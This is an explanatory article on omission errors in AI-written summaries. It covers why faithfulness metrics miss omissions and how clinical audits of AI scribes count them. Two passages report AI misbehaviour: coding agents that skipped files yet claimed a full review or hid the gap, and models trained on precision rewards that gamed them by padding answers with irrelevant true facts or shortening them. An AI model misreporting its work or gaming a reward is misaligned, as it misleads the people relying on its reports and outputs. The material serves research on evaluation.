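# Omission errors in AI-written summaries and why faithfulness scores miss them

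## What is an omission error in a summary?

An omission error occurs when a summary leaves out content that the original text contained and the reader needed. The computer scientist Karen Sparck Jones, in *Automatic summarising* (1998), defines summarising as a "reductive transformation of source text to summary text" that keeps or generalises what is important. A person or a language model can get this wrong by adding something the original does not support or by dropping something that mattered. Researchers have given additions far more attention. In *Dont ignore omissions!*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter describes a quick search of the papers from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, that found 96 papers for "hallucination" and none for "omission".

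The vocabulary for both failures is small. The source is the text that someone summarizes, such as a memo, a medical record or the transcript of a meeting. A claim is one statement in the summary that a checker can test on its own, so a sentence about a bridge's drains and its handrail holds two claims. An unsupported claim is a statement that the source contradicts or does not contain; most people know it as a hallucination. Faithfulness is the share of a summary's claims that the source supports:

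faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary

A key fact is a single fact from the source that a good summary should contain. Coverage, which many papers call recall or completeness, is the share of key facts that the summary contains:

coverage = key facts present in the summary ÷ all key facts

*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024), which uses a language model to check summaries, gives an example with a three-sentence summary and a list of four key facts. Only one sentence is free of factual errors, so faithfulness is 33%. Three of the four key facts appear in the summary, so coverage is 75%. *FineSurE* scores faithfulness by whole sentences, so one wrong detail makes the entire sentence count as an error. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting each summary into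 single facts first.

To measure faithfulness, a checker needs the summary and the source. To measure coverage, it also needs a list of key facts. In FineSurE, people write this list, or a model derives it from a reference summary, a human-written summary used as a standard of comparison. Human writing is still a reasonable standard. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), people compared reference summaries with those of five recent models and ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the dataset. The human summaries were more informative and faithful, while the models' summaries often read more smoothly.

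Every summary leaves things out, so whether an omission is an error depends on who will read the summary and for what purpose. Sparck Jones called the general-purpose summary an illusion and held that a summary's proper content depends on its audience, its use and the situation in which people will use it. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, give the example of a paper on mRNA vaccines. A biomedical researcher may want the methods and statistics, while a family physician may want the contraindications and advice for patients. A reference summary written for the researcher would be a poor standard for judging a summary meant for the physician. Reiter adds that leaving out unimportant material may do no harm, and that including it may make the text less useful. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, apply the same condition in a detector for summaries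 of patient records. It flags a sentence from the notes only if clinicians would probably have included it and the summary does not cover it.

People disagree about how much the loss of a particular fact matters to a summary's reader and purpose, but some omissions are hard to defend for any reader. Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, asked language models to summarize videos, including one of an accident between a car and a pedestrian. Most summaries of that video left out its most central event.

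Omission errors matter because many people act on summaries of material they will not read, and, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out, a missing fact leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Its *Google users are less likely to click on links*, based on the browsing records of 900 adults from March 2025, found that people followed a link inside Google's AI summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), 39% of the workers who read documents for their job used AI to do it, and across ten kinds of task workers kept 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. Software developers also increasingly rely on the reports that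 coding agents, which carry out programming work on their own, write about what they did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logs of real sessions and found that a report mentioned about one action in eleven. That is not an error in itself, since nobody wants a list of every file the agent opened. More seriously, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found that agents asked to review sets of files left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

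### A bridge inspection memo

An invented case gives the definitions something to work on. An engineer inspects a road bridge and writes a memo that contains eight facts:

1. The bridge may stay open to cars.
2. A load-bearing girder has a crack.
3. A 10-tonne weight limit applies until the repair is complete.
4. The inspection took place on 3 March.
5. The bridge dates from 1974.
6. The road surface is in good condition.
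7. The drains are clear.
8. The handrail needs new paint.

Facts 1 to 3 are the key facts for anyone deciding what may cross, and the other five are minor. Three summarizers each reduce the memo to four sentences of one claim each.

> Summary A: The bridge may stay open to cars. A load-bearing girder has a crack. A 10-tonne weight limit applies until the repair is complete. The inspection took place on 3 March.

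> Summary B: The bridge may stay open to cars. The road surface is in good condition. The drains are clear. The handrail needs new paint.

> Summary C: The bridge may stay open to cars. A load-bearing girder has a crack. A 20-tonne weight limit applies until the repair is complete. The inspection took place on 3 March.

Suppose the operator of a 15-tonne truck has only one of these summaries to go by. After reading summary A, the operator takes another road. After reading summary C, the operator crosses the bridge, believing there are 5 tonnes to spare. After reading summary B, the operator probably crosses too. The word "cars" might make a careful operator hesitate, but a sound road surface, clear drains and a shabby handrail suggest that nothing much is wrong with the bridge.

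Summary B would mislead truck operators most, although every sentence in it is true. Summary C keeps trucks heavier than 20 tonnes off, so the operator of a 40-tonne truck would turn back after reading it, but might well drive on after reading Summary B. Summary C also mentions the crack, which gives any operator a reason to ask for the memo, and Summary B gives no such reason. Summary C could be worse for a 15-tonne truck, because it gives the wrong answer for trucks between 10 and 20 tonnes and a definite figure invites more trust than no figure.

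### Three kinds of omission

Some missing facts leave the rest of the summary true and do not change how anyone reads it, so they harm only the readers who needed them. Summary A omits the handrail, which leads nobody to a false conclusion about the bridge. This is not an error for the truck operator, but it is an omission error for the crew that maintains the handrails, because they do not learn that there is a job to do.

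A missing qualifier is more harmful, because it makes the remaining text misleading. If a summarizer cuts "to cars" from the memo's opening fact, "The bridge may stay open" is still true, but most drivers will assume it includes trucks. Summary B leaves out the weight limit, so its one true sentence about cars and three true sentences about upkeep together give a false picture. News articles can mislead in the same way. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) includes a definition that covers articles whose statements may all be true but that lack facts a reasonable reader needs to judge the main claim fairly. One of its examples is an article that reports a 15% rise in a district's crime without mentioning that the police had changed how they count incidents. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) study news previews, the headline and picture that people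 see on social media before they open an article. They treat a preview as misleading when someone who sees only the preview would come away with a substantially different idea of the event from someone who reads the whole article. They found that the usual cause is missing background.

In the remaining kind, the loss of one fact makes a surviving sentence false. For example, a summary of the memo could leave out the cracked girder and put the sentence about the weight limit straight after the one about the handrail: "The handrail needs new paint. A 10-tonne weight limit applies until the repair is complete." The second sentence is unchanged from the memo, but "the repair" now refers to the painting, so a reader would conclude that the limit ends when the painting is done.

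*Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) examines how cutting alone can distort a text. It studies extractive summaries, which consist of sentences or parts of sentences copied from the source. Because an extractive system adds no words of its own, its errors come from what it leaves out and how the remaining pieces fit together. Many researchers had assumed that copying prevented such errors. Zhang and colleagues ran 16 extractive systems on 100 English news articles and had people label the resulting 1,600 summaries for five types of error.

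| Error type | What goes wrong | Share of summaries | Effect on what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "that" or "she" now points to the wrong thing | 3.9% | False |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word points to nothing, or could point to several things | 15.4% | True but ambiguous |
| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or a fragment attaches to the wrong neighbour | 1.1% | False |
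| Incomplete discourse | A linking word such as "but" has lost the statement it answered | 10.7% | True but ambiguous |
| Other misleading information | The selection leaves a wrong impression or a very different mood | 4.9% | True but misleading |

One article in the set reports that most climbers who attempt Mount Everest fail to reach the top, that climbers leave thousands of pounds of trash on the mountain, and that an Indian army team therefore plans to collect some of it. One system copied the sentence about failed climbs and the sentence that begins "That's why", but left out the part about trash between them, so in its summary the army team goes because most climbers fail. Another system joined two fragments in a way that made it seem that more than 200 climbers had died "to clean up the trash", when they had died trying to climb the mountain.

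Of the 1,600 summaries, 484 (30.3%) had at least one of the five problems. The shares in the table add up to more because some summaries had several. The two types that make a sentence false account for at most 81 summaries, about 5%, and nearly all the other problems are in text that is still true. Incomplete coreference and incomplete discourse are often the mildest types, since a stray "but" may confuse a reader without making them believe anything untrue. The count for other misleading information is strict, though, because two people labelled each summary and Zhang and colleagues counted it as misleading only when both thought so. At least one labeller marked 149 summaries, and both marked 79.

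The simplest method, which copies the first three sentences of the article and so keeps a stretch of text intact, had the fewest problems. The two systems that choose the pieces whose wording best matches a reference summary had the most. Matching a good summary apparently does little to prevent problems when the pieces come from scattered places. Existing automatic measures also did not do well at identifying the bad summaries. Zhang and colleagues compared five measures with the human labels, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The best measure reached 0.37, and the other four reached 0.17 or less.

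All 16 systems date from 2022 or earlier, and current language models mostly write their own sentences. Zhang and colleagues note that all five types of error can also occur in summaries written this way, but the study's percentages don't show how often a current model makes them.

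## Why can a summary that leaves out a key fact get a perfect faithfulness score?

Summary B of the bridge memo omits the cracked girder and the weight limit. All four of its claims are in the memo, so its faithfulness score is 4 ÷ 4, or 100%. Summary A, which a truck operator could safely rely on, also scores 4 ÷ 4. Summary C, which gives the wrong weight limit, scores 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. Even a checker that made no mistakes would produce these scores.

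A faithfulness score divides the number of supported claims in a summary by the total number of claims in it, so it doesn't count facts the summary leaves out. If the source supports every claim, deleting some of them leaves the score at 100%, as long as at least one remains. Summary A cut down to "The inspection took place on 3 March" scores 1 ÷ 1. Deleting an unsupported claim even raises the score. Summary C scores 3 ÷ 3 without its sentence about the weight limit, but it then gives the operator of a 40-tonne truck no figure that would make them turn back.

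Most of the faithfulness metrics covered in *Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025), a survey of more than 40 studies, test only for additions and contradictions. The survey describes faithfulness more strictly, as support from the source "without adding, omitting, or contradicting information".

### How the main metrics work

One family of metrics relies on entailment. A premise entails a hypothesis if anyone who accepts the premise must also accept the hypothesis. The metric uses a model to estimate how likely it is that the source, as the premise, entails the summary, as the hypothesis. If the memo entails "the bridge may stay open to cars and the drains are clear", it also entails either half alone, so removing one of the claims never makes the summary harder to support.

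FactCC, an early metric of this kind, is a classifier that learned from sentences that a program had altered, for instance by swapping a name or adding a negation. SummaC pairs every sentence of the source with every sentence of the summary and estimates entailment for each pair. Its simplest version then keeps the best match for each summary sentence and takes the average:

SummaC score = average, over the summary's sentences, of the highest entailment probability from any source sentence

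For summary B, this gives a grid with eight rows, one for each fact in the memo, and four columns, one for each sentence of the summary. The formula averages the highest probability in each column. Every column contains one probability close to 1, so the score is also close to 1. The rows for the girder and the weight limit contain no high probabilities, but this doesn't lower the score because the formula only takes maximums by column. AlignScore compares the summary with longer chunks of the source and uses a model trained on several related tasks, but it too measures how well the source supports what the summary contains.

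We could reverse the comparison and count how many of the memo's eight sentences have a match in the summary. The score would then show that something was missing, but summaries A and B would both get 4 ÷ 8, because the sentences about the cracked girder and the handrail's paint would count equally.

Other metrics split the text into single claims and check them one at a time. FActScore, which many later methods copy, reports the share of claims that a trusted source supports. The claims come from the summary, so the metric never checks a fact that the summary leaves out.

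Question-based metrics can also miss omissions if their questions come only from the summary. QAFactEval picks out noun phrases in the summary, writes a question that each phrase answers, has a model answer the same question from the source, and compares the two answers. Summary C leads to a question such as "What weight limit applies until the repair is complete?" The memo's answer is 10 tonnes and the summary's is 20, so the score drops. Summary B leads to questions about the road surface, the drains and the handrail, and the memo gives the same answer to each. There would be a question about the girder only if questions also came from the memo. Some metrics do take questions from both texts, as Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) point out in *BUMP*, a benchmark for testing faithfulness metrics. QuestEval is one of them, and the half that starts from the source effectively tests coverage.

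Many evaluators now give a language model the source and the summary and ask for a verdict. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested three published prompts for such judges in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. With one prompt, the judge verifies a list of the summary's claims. With the other two, it checks the whole summary for unsupported content. A judge following any of these prompts has no reason to mention the girder. Evaluators can also tell the judge to look for omissions, but that is a different test from checking faithfulness.

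Real checkers also make mistakes. Tamber and colleagues tested entailment models, claim checkers and judges on four sets of summaries that people had labelled. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of sound summaries a checker passes and the share of flawed ones it catches, so guessing scores 50%. Every method averaged below 78% across the four sets. A real checker could therefore give Summary B less than a perfect score, but only by wrongly flagging one of its four true sentences.

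Sentence-by-sentence checks can also miss omissions that make a remaining sentence false. In the memo example where the weight limit follows the handrail, "until the repair is complete" seems to refer to the painting. A checker that compares that sentence on its own with the memo passes it because the memo contains the identical sentence.

### What benchmarks and leaderboards count as an error

Researchers choose between faithfulness metrics by testing them on collections of flawed summaries. The flaws are mostly additions and alterations, so a metric can do well on these tests even if it can't detect omissions.

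Ma and colleagues built BUMP from 889 pairs of news article summaries. Each pair consists of a reference summary and a copy into which a person has inserted a single error. Six of the seven error types cover a wrong action, a wrong person or thing involved in it, or a wrong circumstance such as its time or place, with the wrong detail taken either from elsewhere in the article or from outside it. The seventh is a pronoun or similar reference that points to the wrong thing or to nothing. Cutting text can cause this last error, as the extractive summaries of Mount Everest showed, but none of the seven types is a missing fact.

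Ma and colleagues checked whether their list of seven error types was complete. For 196 of the pairs, people could insert any error they liked, and only five of the results fell outside the list. But people were asked for an unfaithful summary, so they had little reason to produce one that was true but incomplete. Most of the metrics under test would also have failed on a pair made by deletion. If someone removes the weight limit from summary A, its score goes from 4 ÷ 4 to 3 ÷ 3, which is the same result.

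*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) can't record omissions because its annotators label only text that appears in a summary. The dataset contains 660 summaries, written by ten models from 66 passages on which automatic detectors often disagreed. Annotators selected the stretches of each summary that they considered unsupported and labeled them "unwanted" for harmful additions and contradictions, "benign" for additions that common knowledge supports, or "questionable" for cases on which people might differ. A summary with no marks counts as consistent. An annotator who noticed that summary B left out the weight limit would have no words to select, so the summary would go into the dataset as a good example.

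The best-known public ranking of models on this kind of error comes from Vectara, a company that builds systems for answering questions from documents. In its current leaderboard, from late 2025, each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles from fields such as law, medicine and sport, some as long as 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Vectara's own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the published hallucination rate is the share of a model's summaries that score below 0.5. At launch the lowest rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other models that reason before they answer had rates above 10%. All of these models are now at least a generation old.

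This rate differs from faithfulness as a share of claims because, in principle, one bad claim is enough to make the whole summary count as wrong. Suppose a model gets each claim wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. Its faithfulness is 99% on average whatever the length of its summaries, but about 4.9% of its five-claim summaries and 9.6% of its ten-claim summaries will contain an error. This matters for omissions because a model that wrote half as much would look about twice as reliable by this rate.

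To guard against models that write nothing, Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and separately reports how many articles each model summarized. The protection against models that write too little is weaker. The leaderboard shows average summary length, but length does not affect the rate. The prompt limits summaries to 20% of the article's length and sets no minimum. The eight facts of the bridge memo come to about 50 words, so a model following this prompt could write at most about ten words. Either "A 10-tonne weight limit applies until the repair is complete" or "The road surface is in good condition" would fit the limit and pass as faithful. The prompt for the older version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* at least specified a summary "covering the core pieces of information described", but the current prompt drops that phrase.

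It is hard to say how much models gain from brevity. In the August 2025 results of the leaderboard's older version, the twelve models with the lowest hallucination rates averaged 58 to 87 words per summary, while Claude Opus 4 averaged 110 words and had a rate of 4.8%. But Flan-T5-large, an old and weak model, averaged only 21 words and had a rate of 18.3%, so ability matters too. Neither version of the leaderboard measures whether the extra words in longer summaries contained anything important.

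### The case for a narrow metric

In the FAQ for its older leaderboard, Vectara agrees that a program that simply copied text from the source would get a perfect score. It calls the quality of a summary a "separate and orthogonal task" and recommends against using the hallucination rate on its own.

It is reasonable for a faithfulness score to ignore omissions, because faithfulness and coverage are different qualities. Someone who wants to repair a summarizer needs to know whether it invents things or leaves them out, and couldn't tell from a single combined score. A faithfulness check also doesn't require deciding what matters to the reader, so the same check can run on legal contracts and football reports.

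Problems arise when people read the score as a measure of overall quality. Vectara's announcement of the new leaderboard, unlike the older questions and answers, says that the dataset helps customers judge "which model is best suited for their specific needs". A customer who summarizes inspection memos for truck operators cannot judge that from the dataset alone.

Summaries can become less complete without scoring lower on faithfulness. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) describes a method that lets a user steer one model, SummLLaMA, towards completeness or conciseness. The paper reports a completeness score of 3.43 when the model is steered towards completeness and 2.40 when it is steered towards conciseness, with a faithfulness score of 0.94 in both cases.

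Researchers have studied hallucination far more than omission. Reiter found 96 papers on hallucination and none on omission at ACL 2025, and 64 and 1 at EMNLP 2025, another large conference in the field. In a copy of the field's main paper archive from early 2024, the ratio was about five to one, so the gap seems to have widened. These counts come from quick keyword searches and probably exaggerate the neglect, because a paper that measures coverage, completeness or recall may never use the word "omission". Still, vocabulary is unlikely to explain a ratio of 64 to 1. Reiter's explanation is that omissions are harder to detect, and that many researchers prefer "low-hanging fruit", problems they already understand fairly well. That seems plausible, since a researcher studying hallucinations can download a detector and several labelled datasets, while one studying omissions must first decide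 what the text should have included.

### What happens when developers train models on the score

A narrow metric does more damage when it is used to train a model. Developers can reward a model for factual accuracy, usually by splitting its answers into claims and checking each against web pages. The share of correct claims is called precision. It is calculated the same way as faithfulness, except that the claims are checked against the web instead of the source.

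Adding a claim raises precision only if the claim is more likely to be right than the average existing claim. If nine of an answer's ten claims are right, adding an eleventh with an 80% chance of being right lowers the expected precision from 90% to about 89%, even though many readers would be glad to have it. The best way for a model to maximize precision is therefore to keep only the claims most likely to be right. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with an extreme case. An answer with one correct fact and an answer with 50 correct facts and no mistakes both get perfect precision, but the single fact is far easier to produce.

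Their experiments at Meta started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and used six sets of questions that call for long answers. They measured precision and the number of supported facts per answer, along with a win rate, or how often a language-model judge preferred the new answer to the original model's. The original model had a precision of 45.0% and averaged 23.5 supported facts per answer.

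In the simplest form of training, the model wrote ten answers to each question, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained it further on the one with the highest precision. Precision rose to 55.9%, but the number of supported facts fell by about a quarter, to 17.5. The model had written every answer in the training set itself, so the loss came purely from choosing by precision. Choosing summaries or summarizers by faithfulness alone could have the same effect.

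In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. When precision was the only reward, precision rose to 69.7% and the number of supported facts also rose, to 30.0, so a reward for accuracy does not always make a model say less. One reason may be that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues divided the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, to avoid dividing by zero. A single correct claim then earns 1 ÷ 2, while ten correct claims earn 10 ÷ 11, so the reward slightly discourages very short answers.

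The answers still got worse. The win rate was 43.5%, below the 50% that would mean no change, and it fell to 36.9% when the reward also counted the number of facts. The model had learned to fill its answers with true statements that were less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, it answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" with one sentence identifying him as an immigration attorney, followed by many correct facts about immigration law. Summary B, with its accurate details of the drains and the handrail, fails in much the same way. The win rate rose above half, to 54.4%, only when the reward also included a judge's comparison with the original model's answer. Precision was then 68.1%, with 29.0 supported facts.

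Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tried a blunter reward. An answer earns 1 if a checker finds nothing in it that contradicts the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Because one mistake loses the whole reward, this seems bound to push a model strongly towards short answers. When they trained Qwen3-8B, another small open model, this way, the number of claims per answer on a set of biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model dropped were wrong.

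That result depended on a penalty in the training for drifting too far from the original model. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened the penalty, the model learned the shortcut and wrote answers too brief to be useful. They also trained a version on a claim-by-claim score instead of the all-or-nothing reward. It shifted towards superficial statements that were hard to get wrong, and its score on a general test of answer quality fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With the all-or-nothing reward, the score was almost unchanged, at 53.9. A count of correct claims doesn't show whether the most useful ones survived, but the stable quality score is some evidence that they did.

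When the same researchers instead used a language model's general quality rating as the reward, the share of incorrect claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. Training on approval also affects what a model leaves out, but here it did not make the model more cautious.

These experiments trained models to answer questions from memory, where mistakes are common and not answering is often the safest choice. A summarizer has the source in front of it and makes fewer unsupported claims, so it probably benefits less from leaving things out, though it can still benefit. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), a length limit cut the rate of unfaithful content in summaries from 9.0% to 5.6% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The paper acknowledges that a shorter text has fewer places for an error to occur. However, the rate for another model, Jais-70B, rose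 from 15.7% to 18.2% under the limit.

### F1@K

The usual repair is to give credit for the amount of correct content as well. F1@K does this with a number K, which stands for how many correct claims a good answer should contain:

precision P = supported claims ÷ all claims

recall R = supported claims ÷ K, with a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R), or 0 if there are no supported claims

The last line is the harmonic mean of P and R, which stays close to the lower of the two. A model cannot make up for a very low recall with perfect precision. With K set to 4, the bridge summaries score as follows:

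| Summary | Supported claims ÷ all claims | P | R | F1@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 ÷ 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 4 ÷ 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 3 ÷ 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "The inspection took place on 3 March" | 1 ÷ 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The one-sentence summary no longer gets full marks. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this form to compare several ways of making models more accurate. One method, which teaches a model to decline when it is likely to be wrong, cut the average score of Qwen3-8B from 65.6 to 30.2 across five sets of questions. Precision alone might have made that method look successful. The paper's own method raised the score to 70.6 by having the model rate the reliability of each step in its reasoning and keep only the reliable content in its final answer.

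Summary B, however, still scores 1.00, because recall in F1@K counts supported claims regardless of which ones they are, so four minor facts are worth as much as the crack and the weight limit. A larger K does not help, because it lowers the scores of summaries A and B by the same amount. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also object to how VeriScore, the claim-checking method that both they and Luo and colleagues use, sets K. It uses one K for an entire dataset, the median number of claims in answers to its questions, so a question with three relevant facts has the same target as one with forty. They preferred to report the number of supported facts.

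A recall score can do better if it has a list of particular facts to look for. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese company Baidu, found that rewards based on FActScore "consistently sacrifice recall for precision". To counter this, the researchers had the original model answer each training question eight times, split the answers into claims, and kept the claims that Wikipedia supported. They removed duplicates and unimportant items to make a checklist, and based part of the reward on the share of the checklist that a new answer got right, so leaving out a listed fact lowers the reward. But the checklist can contain only facts that the original model produced in at least one of its eight attempts, so leaving out any other fact does not lower the reward.

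The source itself can supply the facts to check a summary against. *SUMONE* (2026) describes a summarizer that condenses the history of an AI agent's work so that the agent can continue from the summary. During training, a model tries to reconstruct hidden blocks of the history, and a judge scores each attempt for precision and for recall, the share of the original block that the attempt recovers. The reward is the sum of the two scores minus a penalty for length, since otherwise the best summary would be a copy of the whole history. A summary that left out the girder would score lower whenever the hidden block mentioned it. But the formula has no term for importance, so leaving out a sentence about the drains could lower the score as much.

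## How often do AI summaries leave out important content?

Counting omissions requires someone to read both the source and the summary and decide what the summary should have included. Most of the people who have done this are clinicians, because hospitals and doctors' offices already use language models to condense patient records and write up consultations. In most of their audits, omissions outnumber unsupported claims, often by a wide margin. The audits do not give a general omission rate because their figures are shares of different things, including sentences (3.45%), summaries (47%) and errors (86.3%).

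### Hospital records and consultations

Ten physicians at the University of California San Diego tried a tool in the hospital's electronic record system that summarizes a patient's earlier notes. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) sorted the physicians' comments on 147 summaries and counted 46 remarks about missing information and 5 about hallucinations or other factual errors. One physician complained that a summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of the source notes mentioned it. Another 27 remarks concerned technical limits, mainly the tool's maximum of 8,192 tokens for notes and summary combined, which in one case let it read only two notes.

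These totals count only the gaps that physicians noticed and wrote down, so the 46 remarks do not mean that 46 of the 147 summaries had omissions. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023, and newer models can take in far more text.

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to write discharge summaries from clinicians' notes on 100 randomly chosen adult emergency visits in San Francisco. The notes had a median length of about 800 words and the summaries 235. Two emergency medicine residents compared each summary with its note and found that 47% of the summaries left out clinically relevant information, 42% contained hallucinations and 10% contained inaccuracies. The most common omissions were physical examination findings, such as a cut or a heart murmur.

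Omissions were at most slightly more common than unsupported claims in this study. Williams and colleagues called a wrong detail an inaccuracy if the note gave the correct value, and a hallucination if it did not. Both are unsupported claims, so the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim is between 42% and 52%. However, 15 of the 48 hallucinations filled in words removed from the notes to protect patients' privacy, a problem that would not arise in normal use.

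The same study tested an older model, GPT-3.5, which hallucinated in 64% of its summaries and omitted something relevant in 50%. Hallucinations fell by about a third from the older model to the newer one, while omissions hardly changed. If that pattern holds more widely, omissions will make up a growing share of errors as models improve, but two models from 2023 are weak evidence for a trend.

The largest count by hand comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They generated 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations and had 50 doctors check the notes and transcripts sentence by sentence. The doctors found 1,712 omitted sentences and 191 hallucinated ones, a ratio of nine to one, or about 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations per note. The reported rates, 3.45% for omissions and 1.47%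 for hallucinations, make the gap look smaller because the omission rate is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, while the hallucination rate is a share of the 12,999 sentences in the notes.

The ratio of omissions to hallucinations is smaller when only serious errors are counted. The doctors marked an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and 286 omissions and 84 hallucinations met that standard. Major omissions were still more than three times as common as major hallucinations, although a hallucination was more likely to be major (44%) than an omission (17%).

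### AI scribes

An AI scribe is a product that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Auditors usually give several products the same mock consultations and classify every error in the notes. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two products on 11 scripts taken from real visits. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five products, and *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4 instead of using a scribe, and compared its notes with a checklist for each case. The most recent audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), covers three commercial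 products. The omission share listed for Anderson and colleagues in the table also comes from this audit.

| Audit | Material | Omissions as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, product A | 22 notes, 66 errors | 83% |
| Biro and colleagues, product B | 22 notes, 61 errors | 54% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 5 products, 14 consultations | 76.3% |
| Draper and colleagues | 7 products, 8 consultations | 83.8% |
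| Kernberg and colleagues | 42 notes, 14 consultations | 86.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes, 142 consultations | 23.1% |

The share of errors that are omissions does not show which tool leaves out more, because it does not reflect the total number of errors. Omissions made up almost the same share for product A in Biro and colleagues' study as for ChatGPT-4, but that study found 2.9 errors per note, while Kernberg and colleagues found 23.6 per case.

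Draper and colleagues asked four doctors to rate how serious each error was. Only 5.3% of omissions received one of the two highest ratings, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations, but omissions were so common that they still made up 60% of the most serious errors. Asgari and colleagues also found that hallucinations were more often serious than omissions in the consultations they studied. In emergency summaries, however, Williams and colleagues found that the average omission had slightly more potential for harm than the average hallucination (0.67 compared with 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 7). The worst error in their study was still a hallucination: GPT-4 filled a redacted gap with a diagnosis of vertigo probably due to a stroke, when the patient had a migraine.

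*One note in three* reports that 31.3% of the notes contained at least one verified failure. That figure covers failures of every kind, including invented patient names and examinations that never took place. Omissions were the third-largest class of failure, behind wrong content (33.5%) and added content (29.3%), and 15.4% of the notes had at least one verified omission. The researchers ran the consultations through the products between June and August 2026, so the systems are much newer than GPT-4, though their makers did not disclose version numbers.

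*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes another exception. Its scribe received both video and sound while people gave their medication histories. Of 2,160 details, such as a medicine's name, strength and dose, it got 46 wrong, recording 36 incorrectly and omitting only 10. It may have omitted so few partly because a model that fills in specific items like these has less to decide about what belongs in the record.

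### Why the rates differ so much

Part of the difference between 3.45% and 47% comes from how the rates are calculated. The notes studied by Asgari and colleagues averaged 3.8 omissions each. If those omissions fell at random, about 98% of notes would contain at least one, so the same data could support a headline figure of 3.45% or 98%. If only major omissions count, the same assumption gives 47% of notes, which happens to equal the figure for GPT-4's emergency summaries. Omissions probably cluster in the harder consultations, so the true shares would be somewhat lower, but the two studies' results are much closer than 3.45% and 47% suggest.

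A rate per transcript sentence is also low because the denominator includes greetings, repetitions, half-finished answers and much else that never belongs in a note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the scribe audit, listed the core facts of consultations partly from the same collection and found an average of about 25 to 33 per consultation, depending on the group. Measured against those averages, 3.8 missing items would be 12% to 15%. This conversion is rough because a sentence and a fact are not the same thing, but it is closer to what a reader would understand by the share of important content that is missing.

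The share of notes found to contain errors also depends on how much reviewers let pass, as the scribe audit showed. Claude Opus 5 first searched the 565 notes and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 as important enough to pursue. It and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute each of these, with a third model settling disagreements, and 618 survived. For a sample of 115 notes, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review the same candidates again with a more lenient instruction to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The model found an error in 27.8% of these notes under its original strict instruction and in 96.5% under the lenient one.

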